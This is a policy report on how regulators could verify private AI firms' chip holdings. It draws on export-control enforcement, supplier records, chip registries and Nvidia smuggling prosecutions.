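# Verifying the compute holdings of private AI firms: lessons from dual-use export enforcement

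## What a compute declaration says and what checking it involves

A compute declaration is a firm's statement to a regulator of which AI chips it owns, rents or uses, and where they are. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have each asked AI firms for similar statements, though not about the same quantity. Export-control agencies have worked on a related problem for decades, trying to learn where sensitive machines went after a sale and who was using them. The US agency responsible, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department, now also controls exports of advanced AI chips, and its experience is the closest precedent for a chip regulator. That experience applies only in part, because an export investigation usually starts from a sale that someone else recorded, whereas a regulator checking a declaration starts from what the firm chose to report.

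### Accelerators, clusters and TPP

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers, often eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards. A cluster is a set of servers with links fast enough for them to work on one job. The links must be fast because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange partial results. Ten thousand accelerators on a fast network can train a model that would be difficult to train on the same number scattered over slow connections.

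Regulators count hardware largely because they cannot measure a model's abilities before it exists. Those abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train the model, and the chips that supply it are expensive physical objects with serial numbers, made by few companies. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the European Commission considers training compute the most suitable measure at present but accepts that it is an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. As algorithms improve, the same chips can produce more capable models, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

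The usual US unit for a chip's power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. For example, the main data-centre version of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The same chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result, 15,832. The formula includes the bit length because a firm could otherwise double or halve the apparent power of its chips by quoting a different number format. Nvidia also advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its brochures, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which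 the chip skips some of the zeros. TPP excludes this shortcut, so anyone who uses the brochure figure in a declaration overstates the H100's performance by a factor of two.

BIS rewrote 3A090, its main control entry for AI chips, in a rule in the Federal Register (2023) to cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. TPP can be added across chips to describe a whole building, so a thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures peak performance, and real jobs run well below it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

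### Owned, installed, rented, used

Suppose a firm owns 10,000 H100s. It has installed 7,500 of them, and the other 2,500 sit in crates until a substation is ready. It rents out 1,500 of the installed chips to a customer and rents another 6,000 from a neocloud, a cloud company whose main business is renting out accelerators. If asked how many accelerators it has, the firm could truthfully answer 10,000 (owned), 7,500 (installed), 16,000 (owned plus rented in) or 12,000 (available for its own use today).

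The amount of computing a firm actually uses also depends on how long its chips run and at what rate. If the firm runs its 12,000 available chips for 30 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, it performs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. An inspector cannot determine that number by walking through a hall of servers, because one firm can perform several times as many operations as another with an identical hall.

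The distinctions matter most when a regulator adds declarations together. If the neocloud declares its 6,000 chips as owned and the tenant declares them as rented, a careless regulator may count them twice. If each assumes that the other will declare them, the chips will be missing from the total. A usable form would therefore require firms to report the four quantities separately, as of a stated date, and to name the landlord or tenant for every rented block.

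### Missing chips and undeclared chips

A declaration can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Missing chips are accelerators that a record places with a firm or at a site but that are not there. Undeclared chips are accelerators that a firm holds or uses but has left out. Take a firm that lists four sites and keeps quiet about a fifth:

| Site | Declared | Actually there |
|---|---|---|
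| A | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| E (not listed) | none | 2,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11,900 |

Inspectors who visit every listed site and count every chip will find 9,400 chips and correctly identify that 600 are missing from site C. But if they then revise the firm's total to 9,400, their figure will be further from the truth than the declaration was.

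They also did not need to count everything to catch the shortfall. With 6 per cent of the declared chips missing, an inspector who picks 50 serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see each chip has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But no sample from the list, however large, can reveal the chips at site E, because they are not on it. Auditors distinguish between testing existence (whether the listed assets are real) and testing completeness (whether all the assets are listed). They test completeness by starting from another record, such as a supplier's invoices.

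Inspectors do learn a little about undeclared chips from visiting listed sites. They may find more accelerators in a hall than the firm declared for it, or a network link to a building that nobody mentioned. The 600 chips missing from site C may be at site E, in which case the shortfall is a lead. But such finds depend on luck, and a firm that wanted to hide a site would take care not to leave these clues.

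Whether overstated or understated holdings are the greater concern depends on what the declaration is for. A firm that has secretly resold restricted chips abroad has a reason to keep listing them at home. If declaring more than a certain amount of computing power brings new duties, a firm has a reason to leave chips out. A regulator of AI developers is more likely to face the second situation.

### How dual-use export control works

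Export enforcement developed in response to goods going missing. It covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and is mainly concerned with diversion, which means a controlled item going to an unauthorised user, use or place.

An exporter first looks up the item on a control list, and may need a licence from BIS depending on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For AI chips, the licence application already contains something close to a declaration. Under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, in the copy on CustomsMobile, the applicant must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total TPP of each item, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity on the order. BIS can also attach conditions, and those for certain chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), cap shipments of a product to China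 and Macau at half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. They also require a third-party laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves, and the recipient to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who stands behind it.

The buyer often signs an end-user statement that lists who will use the goods, where and for what purpose, and promises not to pass them on without permission. Dishonest buyers will sign it too, but the statement is still useful because it records a claim that officials can later test and hold somebody responsible for.

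Export officials test declarations through end-use checks, which are government visits or inquiries to confirm who uses an exported item and for what. Before BIS grants a licence, an official may check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to see whether the goods are at the location recorded in the paperwork. The official brings a list that the seller and the licensing agency drew up, which is a large advantage over using one that the inspected firm wrote.

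Sanctions back up the checks. BIS can put a foreign party on the Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods, and these licences are usually refused. Exporters and buyers who break the rules risk fines, orders that bar them from the export trade and, in criminal cases, prison.

Export checks apply only when goods cross a border. A US company that buys accelerators from a US supplier and installs them in Texas needs no export licence, so it signs no end-user statement and no official comes to verify the delivery. The export system therefore offers methods to copy for verifying what American AI firms hold at home, but hardly any records of those holdings.

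### What governments have asked firms to declare

The most direct attempt to fill that gap was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A separate duty covered companies developing the most powerful models.

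On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed a standing regulation, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A firm would have had to notify BIS by e-mail each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. The firm would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. After a notification, a firm with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

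The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high, equivalent to about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed or about 101,000 at their 16-bit speed. The proposal gave no bit length, an ambiguity that TPP removes, although the words "theoretical maximum" suggest the smaller number of chips. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It had dropped the order's condition that the machines sit in one data centre, which removed one obvious way to split a cluster on paper. But a firm with several clusters of 40,000 H100s and no fast links between them would still have had no cluster to report. A firm that only rented its computing power could have argued that it "possessed" nothing, though a big enough training run would have required it to report anyway.

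The text of the draft regulation prescribed no inventory of chips and no procedure for inspecting them, so it provided little means of checking the declarations it would have produced. BIS's questions had to cover training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. BIS could also have asked about cluster locations and computing power, since the list was open-ended and the executive order itself called for both.

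The rule appears never to have become final. AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in November 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates providers of general-purpose AI models based on the computing used to train a model, whoever owns the chips. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the same filing that its model poses no such risk. Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also requires providers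 to keep up-to-date technical documentation, which the authorities can ask to see. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the computing resources used for training and the training time.

Such a figure can at least be cross-checked. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For the hardware estimate, 10,000 H100s running for 35 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. For the model estimate, a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the result is also 1.2 × 10^25. If a provider's two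 figures disagree badly, something in its file is wrong. The comparison cannot reveal a training run that the provider never mentioned. For undeclared runs, the possibilities that Erben and colleagues discuss include protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The difference between misreported and undeclared runs in Europe is thus similar to the one between missing and undeclared chips, even though the Act has no register of chips.

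### What is in force in December 2026

The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They reveal how much computing went into particular models, but they don't cover chips that a firm owns and has not used for training, or the location of most of its chips.

The United States appears to have no general federal requirement to declare accelerators held domestically, and state AI laws require safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers rather than chip counts. A federal requirement does not look close either. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, the White House presented an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's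 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint every year. Those reports would help locate large sites, but the bill is not about chips.

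The United States does have a growing set of duties for chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. The 2024 domestic reporting threshold, measured at 8-bit speed, was some 67 times higher.

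The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the government receives certain reports, and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. These reports are perhaps the closest thing to a compute declaration in current US law. They cover only some of an American firm's chips in those five countries, and they are harder for the holder to distort because they come from the supplier.

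### Private firms and their reasons for secrecy

A regulator without a declaration would normally turn to public records, which contain much less about private firms than about listed ones. A company with shares on a US exchange has to publish audited accounts, report every quarter and disclose its major commitments. Its executives personally certify the figures, and investors check them for inconsistencies. A private company in the United States generally publishes no accounts, and outsiders may not even learn who owns it. A listed company's accounts give a regulator a total that the firm did not prepare for the regulator, but the total is in dollars, and a line for "servers and network equipment" can cover many kinds of machine. Private firms often have audited accounts too, for their lenders and investors, but a regulator needs legal power or the firm's consent to read them.

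Firms have legitimate reasons not to disclose their chips, so silence alone is not suspicious. Competitors can use the size of a cluster and the date it comes online to estimate how large a firm's next model could be and when to expect it. Suppliers and landlords who know how badly a firm needs capacity can charge it more. Contracts with cloud companies often forbid disclosure, and a cloud company owes its own customers confidentiality. A list of sites with the number of chips at each is also a physical and digital security risk, because it is useful to thieves, saboteurs and foreign intelligence services.

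Most of these concerns are about the public or rivals seeing the figures, and a regulator can address them with confidentiality rules. BIS's 2024 proposal would have collected the information under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publishing it unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. The security worry is harder to address with confidentiality rules, because a complete register would put the location of every large cluster in one government file. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

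## Counting chips from sales and shipping records

A regulator looking for undeclared chips can start with the records of the firm's suppliers. Every accelerator passes through several companies before it is used, and each company bills the next, so the sellers' invoices can reveal purchases that the firm has hidden. But each seller usually knows its own customer and little about what happens to the chips after the sale.

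### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia designs accelerators but does not manufacture them. A foundry, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. A packaging plant cuts each wafer into pieces called dies and joins them to stacks of memory. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards, and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro install the boards in servers.

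Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company's supply chain was "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). By his account, Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which add other companies' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. Distributors are often involved too. Nvidia does not sell most of its data-centre GPUs directly to the companies that use them, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in an article on Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia.

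Companies keep records of these handovers for billing, warranty claims and stock control, so the detail varies from one to the next. A typical chain looks like this:

| Handover | Usual record | Who keeps it | Does it identify the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packaging plant | Wafer batches and test results | Foundry, designer | By batch, sometimes by position on the wafer |
| Packaging and board assembly to designer | Finished-goods and test records | Manufacturer, designer | Yes, by serial number |
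| Designer to server maker | Invoice, packing list, warranty file | Both companies | Invoice: quantity only. Warranty file: usually yes |
| Server maker to distributor | Invoice, delivery note, build record | Server maker | Delivery note: the server only. Build record: each chip inside it |
| Distributor to buyer | Invoice, delivery note, end-user statement | Distributor, buyer | Often the server, rarely the chip |
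| Shipment across a border | Export and import declarations | Customs authorities | No: product code, quantity, value and recipient |
| Arrival at the data centre | Asset register | Operator | Yes, if staff scan each board |

The server maker's build record is probably the most useful of these, because it links the serial number on the outside of a machine to those of the accelerators inside. Without it, a regulator can estimate the number of chips by counting servers and multiplying by eight, but cannot tell whether the chips in a data hall are the ones the supplier sent there.

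Customs data is coarser, but outsiders have learned a surprising amount from it. Asia Times relayed a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to the Chinese company Inspur. The reporters used thousands of shipping records, company documents and supply contracts to establish that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, combined South-East Asian trade data with company data and Chinese government records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Such investigations can expose a trading network, but they take months and tend to produce a dollar total. A regulator who wants to check a number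 of chips has to convert that total using a guessed price per server.

### How a registry would work

A chip registry would combine the separate records. The producer would enter each accelerator's serial number and performance when it left the factory. For every later sale, the seller and the buyer would each file a report, and the registry would move the chip to the buyer's account. Owners would also report scrapped chips. The regulator could then compare the serial numbers registered to a firm with the firm's declaration.

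A registry is most useful when somebody fails to report a transfer. Suppose a firm secretly sells 500 chips to a buyer who wants no record of the deal. The registry still lists the chips under the firm's name, so an inspector who asks to see them will find them missing, and the firm will have to explain where they went. To avoid this, the firm would need a buyer willing to register the chips in its own name, and that buyer would then have to account for them.

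The research group Convergence Analysis, which studied the idea before the 2024 US election, proposed that BIS run such a system, registering chips when they are made and requiring transfers to be reported. It found precedents in arms export rules, which already require American organisations to report some transfers. It also considered security features built into the chips, but concluded that these were hard to implement and that owners could probably bypass them.

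The case for a registry rests partly on how few companies would have to take part at the start. Convergence Analysis thought the government could enforce registration at manufacture by dealing with two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. That figure is now old, but there are still few large sellers. The group expected a registry to reduce smuggling and to show the government how much computing power the main AI organisations had, which is what a regulator of compute declarations wants to know.

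One objection is that BIS may not have the money to receive and check millions of entries. Convergence Analysis described the agency as severely underfunded. According to Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, BIS was still struggling in July 2026 to run even its existing checks on a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar does not expect this to close the gap.

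Transfers abroad are another problem because the United States has no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could threaten to cut off companies that refuse, but Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the surveillance. This gap matters a great deal for catching smugglers, but much less for checking what an American firm holds at home, because the seller and buyer there are usually both subject to US law.

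Some firms will also oppose a registry because it could lead to limits on computing power. Convergence Analysis argued that registration would not slow innovation because it restricts nothing by itself. It added that a registry would make it easier to limit an organisation's total computing power, and anyone who dislikes such limits can reasonably count that against a registry.

Any registry would also start after many chips were already in use. Newsio (2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "millions of controlled GPUs" were in service at businesses, homes and schools. For those chips, the registry would have to rely on old sales records or unverified reports from their owners.

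### The stock balance

A regulator does not need a full registry to use suppliers' records. Auditors of warehouses rely on a simple identity, which applies equally well to accelerators:

opening stock + purchases − resales − retirements = closing stock

A hypothetical firm declares that it held 40,000 chips at the start of the year, bought 70,000, resold 6,000 and retired 4,000, which leaves 100,000 at the end. The regulator asks the firm's suppliers how many chips they delivered, and their answers total 82,000.

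| | Firm's declaration | With suppliers' deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Purchases | + 70,000 | + 82,000 |
| Resales | − 6,000 | − 6,000 |
| Retirements | − 4,000 | − 4,000 |
| Closing stock | 100,000 | 112,000 |

The gap is 12,000 chips. If they are H100s, their combined TPP is about 190 million, nearly 16 times BIS's threshold for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Inspectors could count exactly 100,000 chips at the declared sites without detecting the other 12,000.

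Suppliers' records and a firm's own count may differ for innocent reasons. A supplier may record a delivery when the chips ship and the firm only when it unpacks them, so the two may count a large late-December shipment in different years. A supplier that replaces faulty chips under warranty may log the replacements as deliveries, while the firm's stock stays the same. A server maker and a distributor may both report the same machines. Chips may have gone to a subsidiary that files its own declaration, or to a landlord's building under the landlord's name. One side may also count dies while the other counts packages, which would double the first count for Nvidia's Blackwell generation because each package contains two large dies.

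The regulator can test each of these explanations. Suppose 5,000 of the 12,000 were in transit, 2,500 were warranty replacements and 3,000 appeared in two suppliers' reports. The 5,000 must appear in the firm's next declaration, the supplier must have records of 2,500 returned chips, and the 3,000 must have the same serial numbers in both reports. That leaves 1,500 unexplained, a more manageable number to investigate. If the records include serial numbers, the regulator can give the firm a list of those 1,500 chips and ask where each one is. If they give only totals, the firm can keep offering new explanations for the difference.

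Other explanations are less innocent. The firm may have installed the chips at an undeclared site, in which case it holds 112,000. It may have resold them without reporting it, in which case it holds 100,000 and someone else, perhaps abroad, has the other 12,000. Or a stranger may have ordered chips in the firm's name. The regulator cannot tell from the balance alone which of these happened, but it has a reason to ask for bank records, delivery addresses and freight documents.

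The totals can also match when the firm's declaration is false. If the firm had 45,000 chips at the start of the year and declared 40,000, the undeclared 5,000 carry forward into every later year without creating a gap. If it writes off 4,000 chips as scrap but moves 3,000 of them to another building, the totals still match. The regulator therefore needs outside evidence for subtractions as well as additions, such as a recycler's receipt for scrapped chips and the buyer's declaration for resold ones. Purchases from a seller that nobody asked will not appear on either side of the balance.

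### Where the records proved false

Smuggling cases are a useful test of these records because they show how dishonest buyers got past them. The cases include only schemes that investigators noticed, so they are not a representative sample. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. One of the prosecutions concerned servers made by Super Micro. Much of what follows is still allegation, although some defendants have pleaded guilty or received judgments. One court excluded key evidence.

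In the Tampa case, the buyer's stated business was false. Prosecutors allege that two of the four defendants owned Janford Realtor, a Florida company that bought Nvidia GPUs and never took part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. It allegedly routed exports through Malaysia and Thailand and received more than $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s.

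A seller's records of this scheme could have been entirely accurate, since they would have shown a real company in Florida buying real chips. Avellar recommends comparing a customer's stated use for the chips with public evidence of its business. The Florida company, an estate agency with no property deals, would have failed that check. But the check depends on the seller being willing to make it, and one of the Tampa defendants allegedly supplied the GPUs through his own electronics company in Alabama.

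The Houston case concerned about $160 million worth of hardware. Newsio reported that one defendant, the owner of a New York technology firm, allegedly acquired GPUs through straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer. The sellers were told that the end customers were in the United States or in countries without restrictions. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse then replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a brand that did not exist. Because the relabeled chips would not have been identified as Nvidia exports, an analyst who compared Nvidia deliveries to the warehouse with Nvidia exports from it would have counted them as still in Houston when they were on their way to China.

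Shipments routed via South-East Asia often did pass through the destination on their papers. In a Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reported, the goods were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and their paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States. Prosecutors said that exports to neither country required a licence at the time, so BIS had no application on file naming an end user. Singapore's investigation concerned servers from Dell and Super Micro that went on to Malaysia. The suspects were accused of misleading the suppliers about who would use the machines, according to Fortune (2025). The new licence requirement for both countries should at least create a document for officials to check, unless the buyer is American.

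One alleged smuggling scheme failed during checks on the buyer. In October 2023, a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He certified in writing that the servers were not going to China and transferred more than $20 million. When he asked the seller to add two associates to an e-mail about its compliance review, the seller noticed that one of them ran a company in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company.

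The signed certificate was no evidence of where the servers would go, and the sellers found the problem by checking more than the certificate. The chip manufacturer's check is especially relevant to a regulator because the buyer was not its direct customer. The case also shows why a regulator should ask suppliers for records of deliveries rather than orders, since the order book would have attributed 750 servers to a company in Thailand that received none.

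### The Taiwanese indictment

Taiwan's written rules for the same kind of sale looked stronger. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold its servers with Nvidia's B300 chips only to approved buyers, who had to promise in writing not to re-export them. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes, reports that an order for eight or more triggered a visit to the buyer's site.

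Flying Tiger Tech, a server trading firm, reportedly obtained approved status and declared that it would use 130 servers itself in Taiwan. A distributor, Albatron Technology, placed the order on its behalf, which reportedly kept Super Micro from examining the buyer more closely. Prosecutors in Keelung announced charges on 24 August 2026. According to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), they said that 74 of the servers had reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 stayed in Taiwan. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, 592 accelerators went to China.

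The prosecutors also charged an Nvidia manager, whom they called the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips. Some defendants allegedly set up fake websites and a company in Japan. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight defendants, while ABC News reported nine. No court had yet ruled on the charges.

If the allegations are true, the sellers' records gave the correct number of servers but the wrong end user and installation site. Another form would not have helped much, since an insider with authority to release the goods could have approved it too. Somebody outside the sale would have had to compare the 130 machines on the invoice with those in Flying Tiger's halls.

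### Features of the market that help and hinder

High prices make accelerators easier to trace than most dual-use goods. The servers in the failed Thai order cost about $227,000 each on average. Buyers at that price need loans, insurance and bank transfers, and each leaves a record with somebody who has money at stake. A firm that hides thousands of chips from a regulator usually also has to hide them from its lenders, or persuade the lenders to keep quiet.

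The small number of chip producers makes only the first sale easier to track. After that, the chips go to many server makers, some of them foreign, each with its own records and part numbers. A regulator in Washington may have to ask a company in Taiwan what it built for a customer in Texas. Distributors and resellers come next, and some of them are small trading companies that can disappear.

Resales are even harder to track. An American firm that sells used accelerators to another does not have to tell the manufacturer. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), reported that some US-based companies with Chinese owners have leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia. The manufacturer's records could still list those chips as being in the United States. The second-hand market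 will probably grow as large firms replace older hardware, making a balance based only on manufacturers' deliveries less accurate.

Chips that a firm designs for its own use may never appear in sales records, because no seller issues an invoice when the firm moves them from its hardware division to its data centres. Examples include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Microsoft's Maia chips. Convergence Analysis noted that most designers other than Nvidia and AMD rented out access to their chips instead of selling them.

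The regulator then has to go back to the foundry, where the count is less exact. Suppose that TSMC delivers 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies on each. If 60 per cent of the dies work, the firm gets 36,000 chips, and if 80 per cent work it gets 48,000. That range of 12,000 chips is as wide as the gap in the stock balance example. The packaging plant has a better figure because it counts finished units. But a design partner such as Broadcom may have placed the order, so the regulator also needs to know who the chips were for. For the few companies that design their own accelerators, the regulator could instead require each company to keep a register of its chips from the packaging plant onwards, and check it against the manufacturers' totals.

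### What Nvidia knew about its buyers

The question of how much a seller can know about where its chips end up became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026. By the beginning of October, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*). At the Senate hearing in December, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He had previously claimed that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in a June letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

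Huang testified that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This may be true but of little use to a regulator, because a company that does not ask its customers where the chips went will rarely believe that they are being diverted. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in March, senators had already made this point, citing BIS guidance that warns exporters against "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information about a buyer. They argued that Nvidia could not outsource its duty to check. One Republican senator has since demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

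Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the hearings had failed at their most important task, establishing how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. In the Council's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he described Huang's answers on numbers as evasive. Huang also maintained that he was not accountable for which companies his customers sold to. That position is weak because a supplier's blacklist does not stop its customers from selling to a blacklisted company unless they have to follow it too. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

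McGuire also pointed to a gap in the law. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence, even though its Chinese parent is on the Entity List, because US export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

The government can count chip sales that required its approval. According to *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales* (Appel, 2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted at least 879,000 powerful chips that Nvidia had sold, with the Commerce Department's permission, to companies linked to the Chinese military. The committee could count them because somebody had filed an application for each sale. No comparable count of the diverted chips has emerged.

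Nvidia has tightened its checks. It sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, then cut its list of authorised customers in Asia by more than half, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Those steps are close to what a regulator would ask for. The size of the cut suggests the earlier checks were fairly loose, although a customer can fail a review without being a smuggler. Huang also told the senators about new compliance posts and software for locating chips. None of this lets outsiders see the results, and Nvidia still decides how much it asks and what it shares.

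Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, asked whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). McGuire proposes that investigators work with Nvidia and all of its customers to determine how many chips went to which data centres, in South-East Asia and elsewhere. Prosecutors have begun to seek Nvidia's help in individual cases, treating it as a witness and sending it subpoenas (AsiaOne, 2026, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*). A regulator that had collected delivery reports from the start could have looked up much of this information without a subpoena, at least as far as the last buyer who reported honestly.

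## On-site checks and their record since the 1990s

A regulator with good delivery records knows which chips should be in a building, but somebody still has to visit to confirm they are there. BIS has sent people abroad for decades to inspect goods ranging from thermal cameras to chipmaking tools. In 1997, after American supercomputers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons centre and a Chinese military institute, Congress ordered visits to every fast computer that US companies sold to about 50 countries. Government auditors have examined the checks several times since, and many of their findings are discouraging.

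### How an end-use check works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published two detailed accounts of on-site checks. *Export Controls* (1999) covers supercomputers, and *Export Controls* (2004) covers dual-use goods in general. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published a newer account, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

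BIS makes a pre-licence check when officials reviewing an application have doubts about the buyer, and it can refuse the licence if the check goes badly. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, too late to stop the sale.

BIS specialists choose cases for post-shipment visits by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. In the early 2000s they gave priority to cases involving "choke-point" technologies, the items that would do most to advance a weapons programme.

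The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts export control officers at embassies and consulates, and they carry out about 88 per cent of all checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Agents sent from the United States or other embassy staff have traditionally done the rest. In the late 1990s, a travelling team usually had two agents, who spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries and also explained US export rules to local businesses.

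The people who carry out these checks have no right to enter a foreign company's premises, so they need the company's cooperation and sometimes its government's. In 2003, Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of a visit, while China had a formal procedure and capped the number of checks each year. India had kept officials out of some facilities, but in May 2003 it let them into every one they asked to see.

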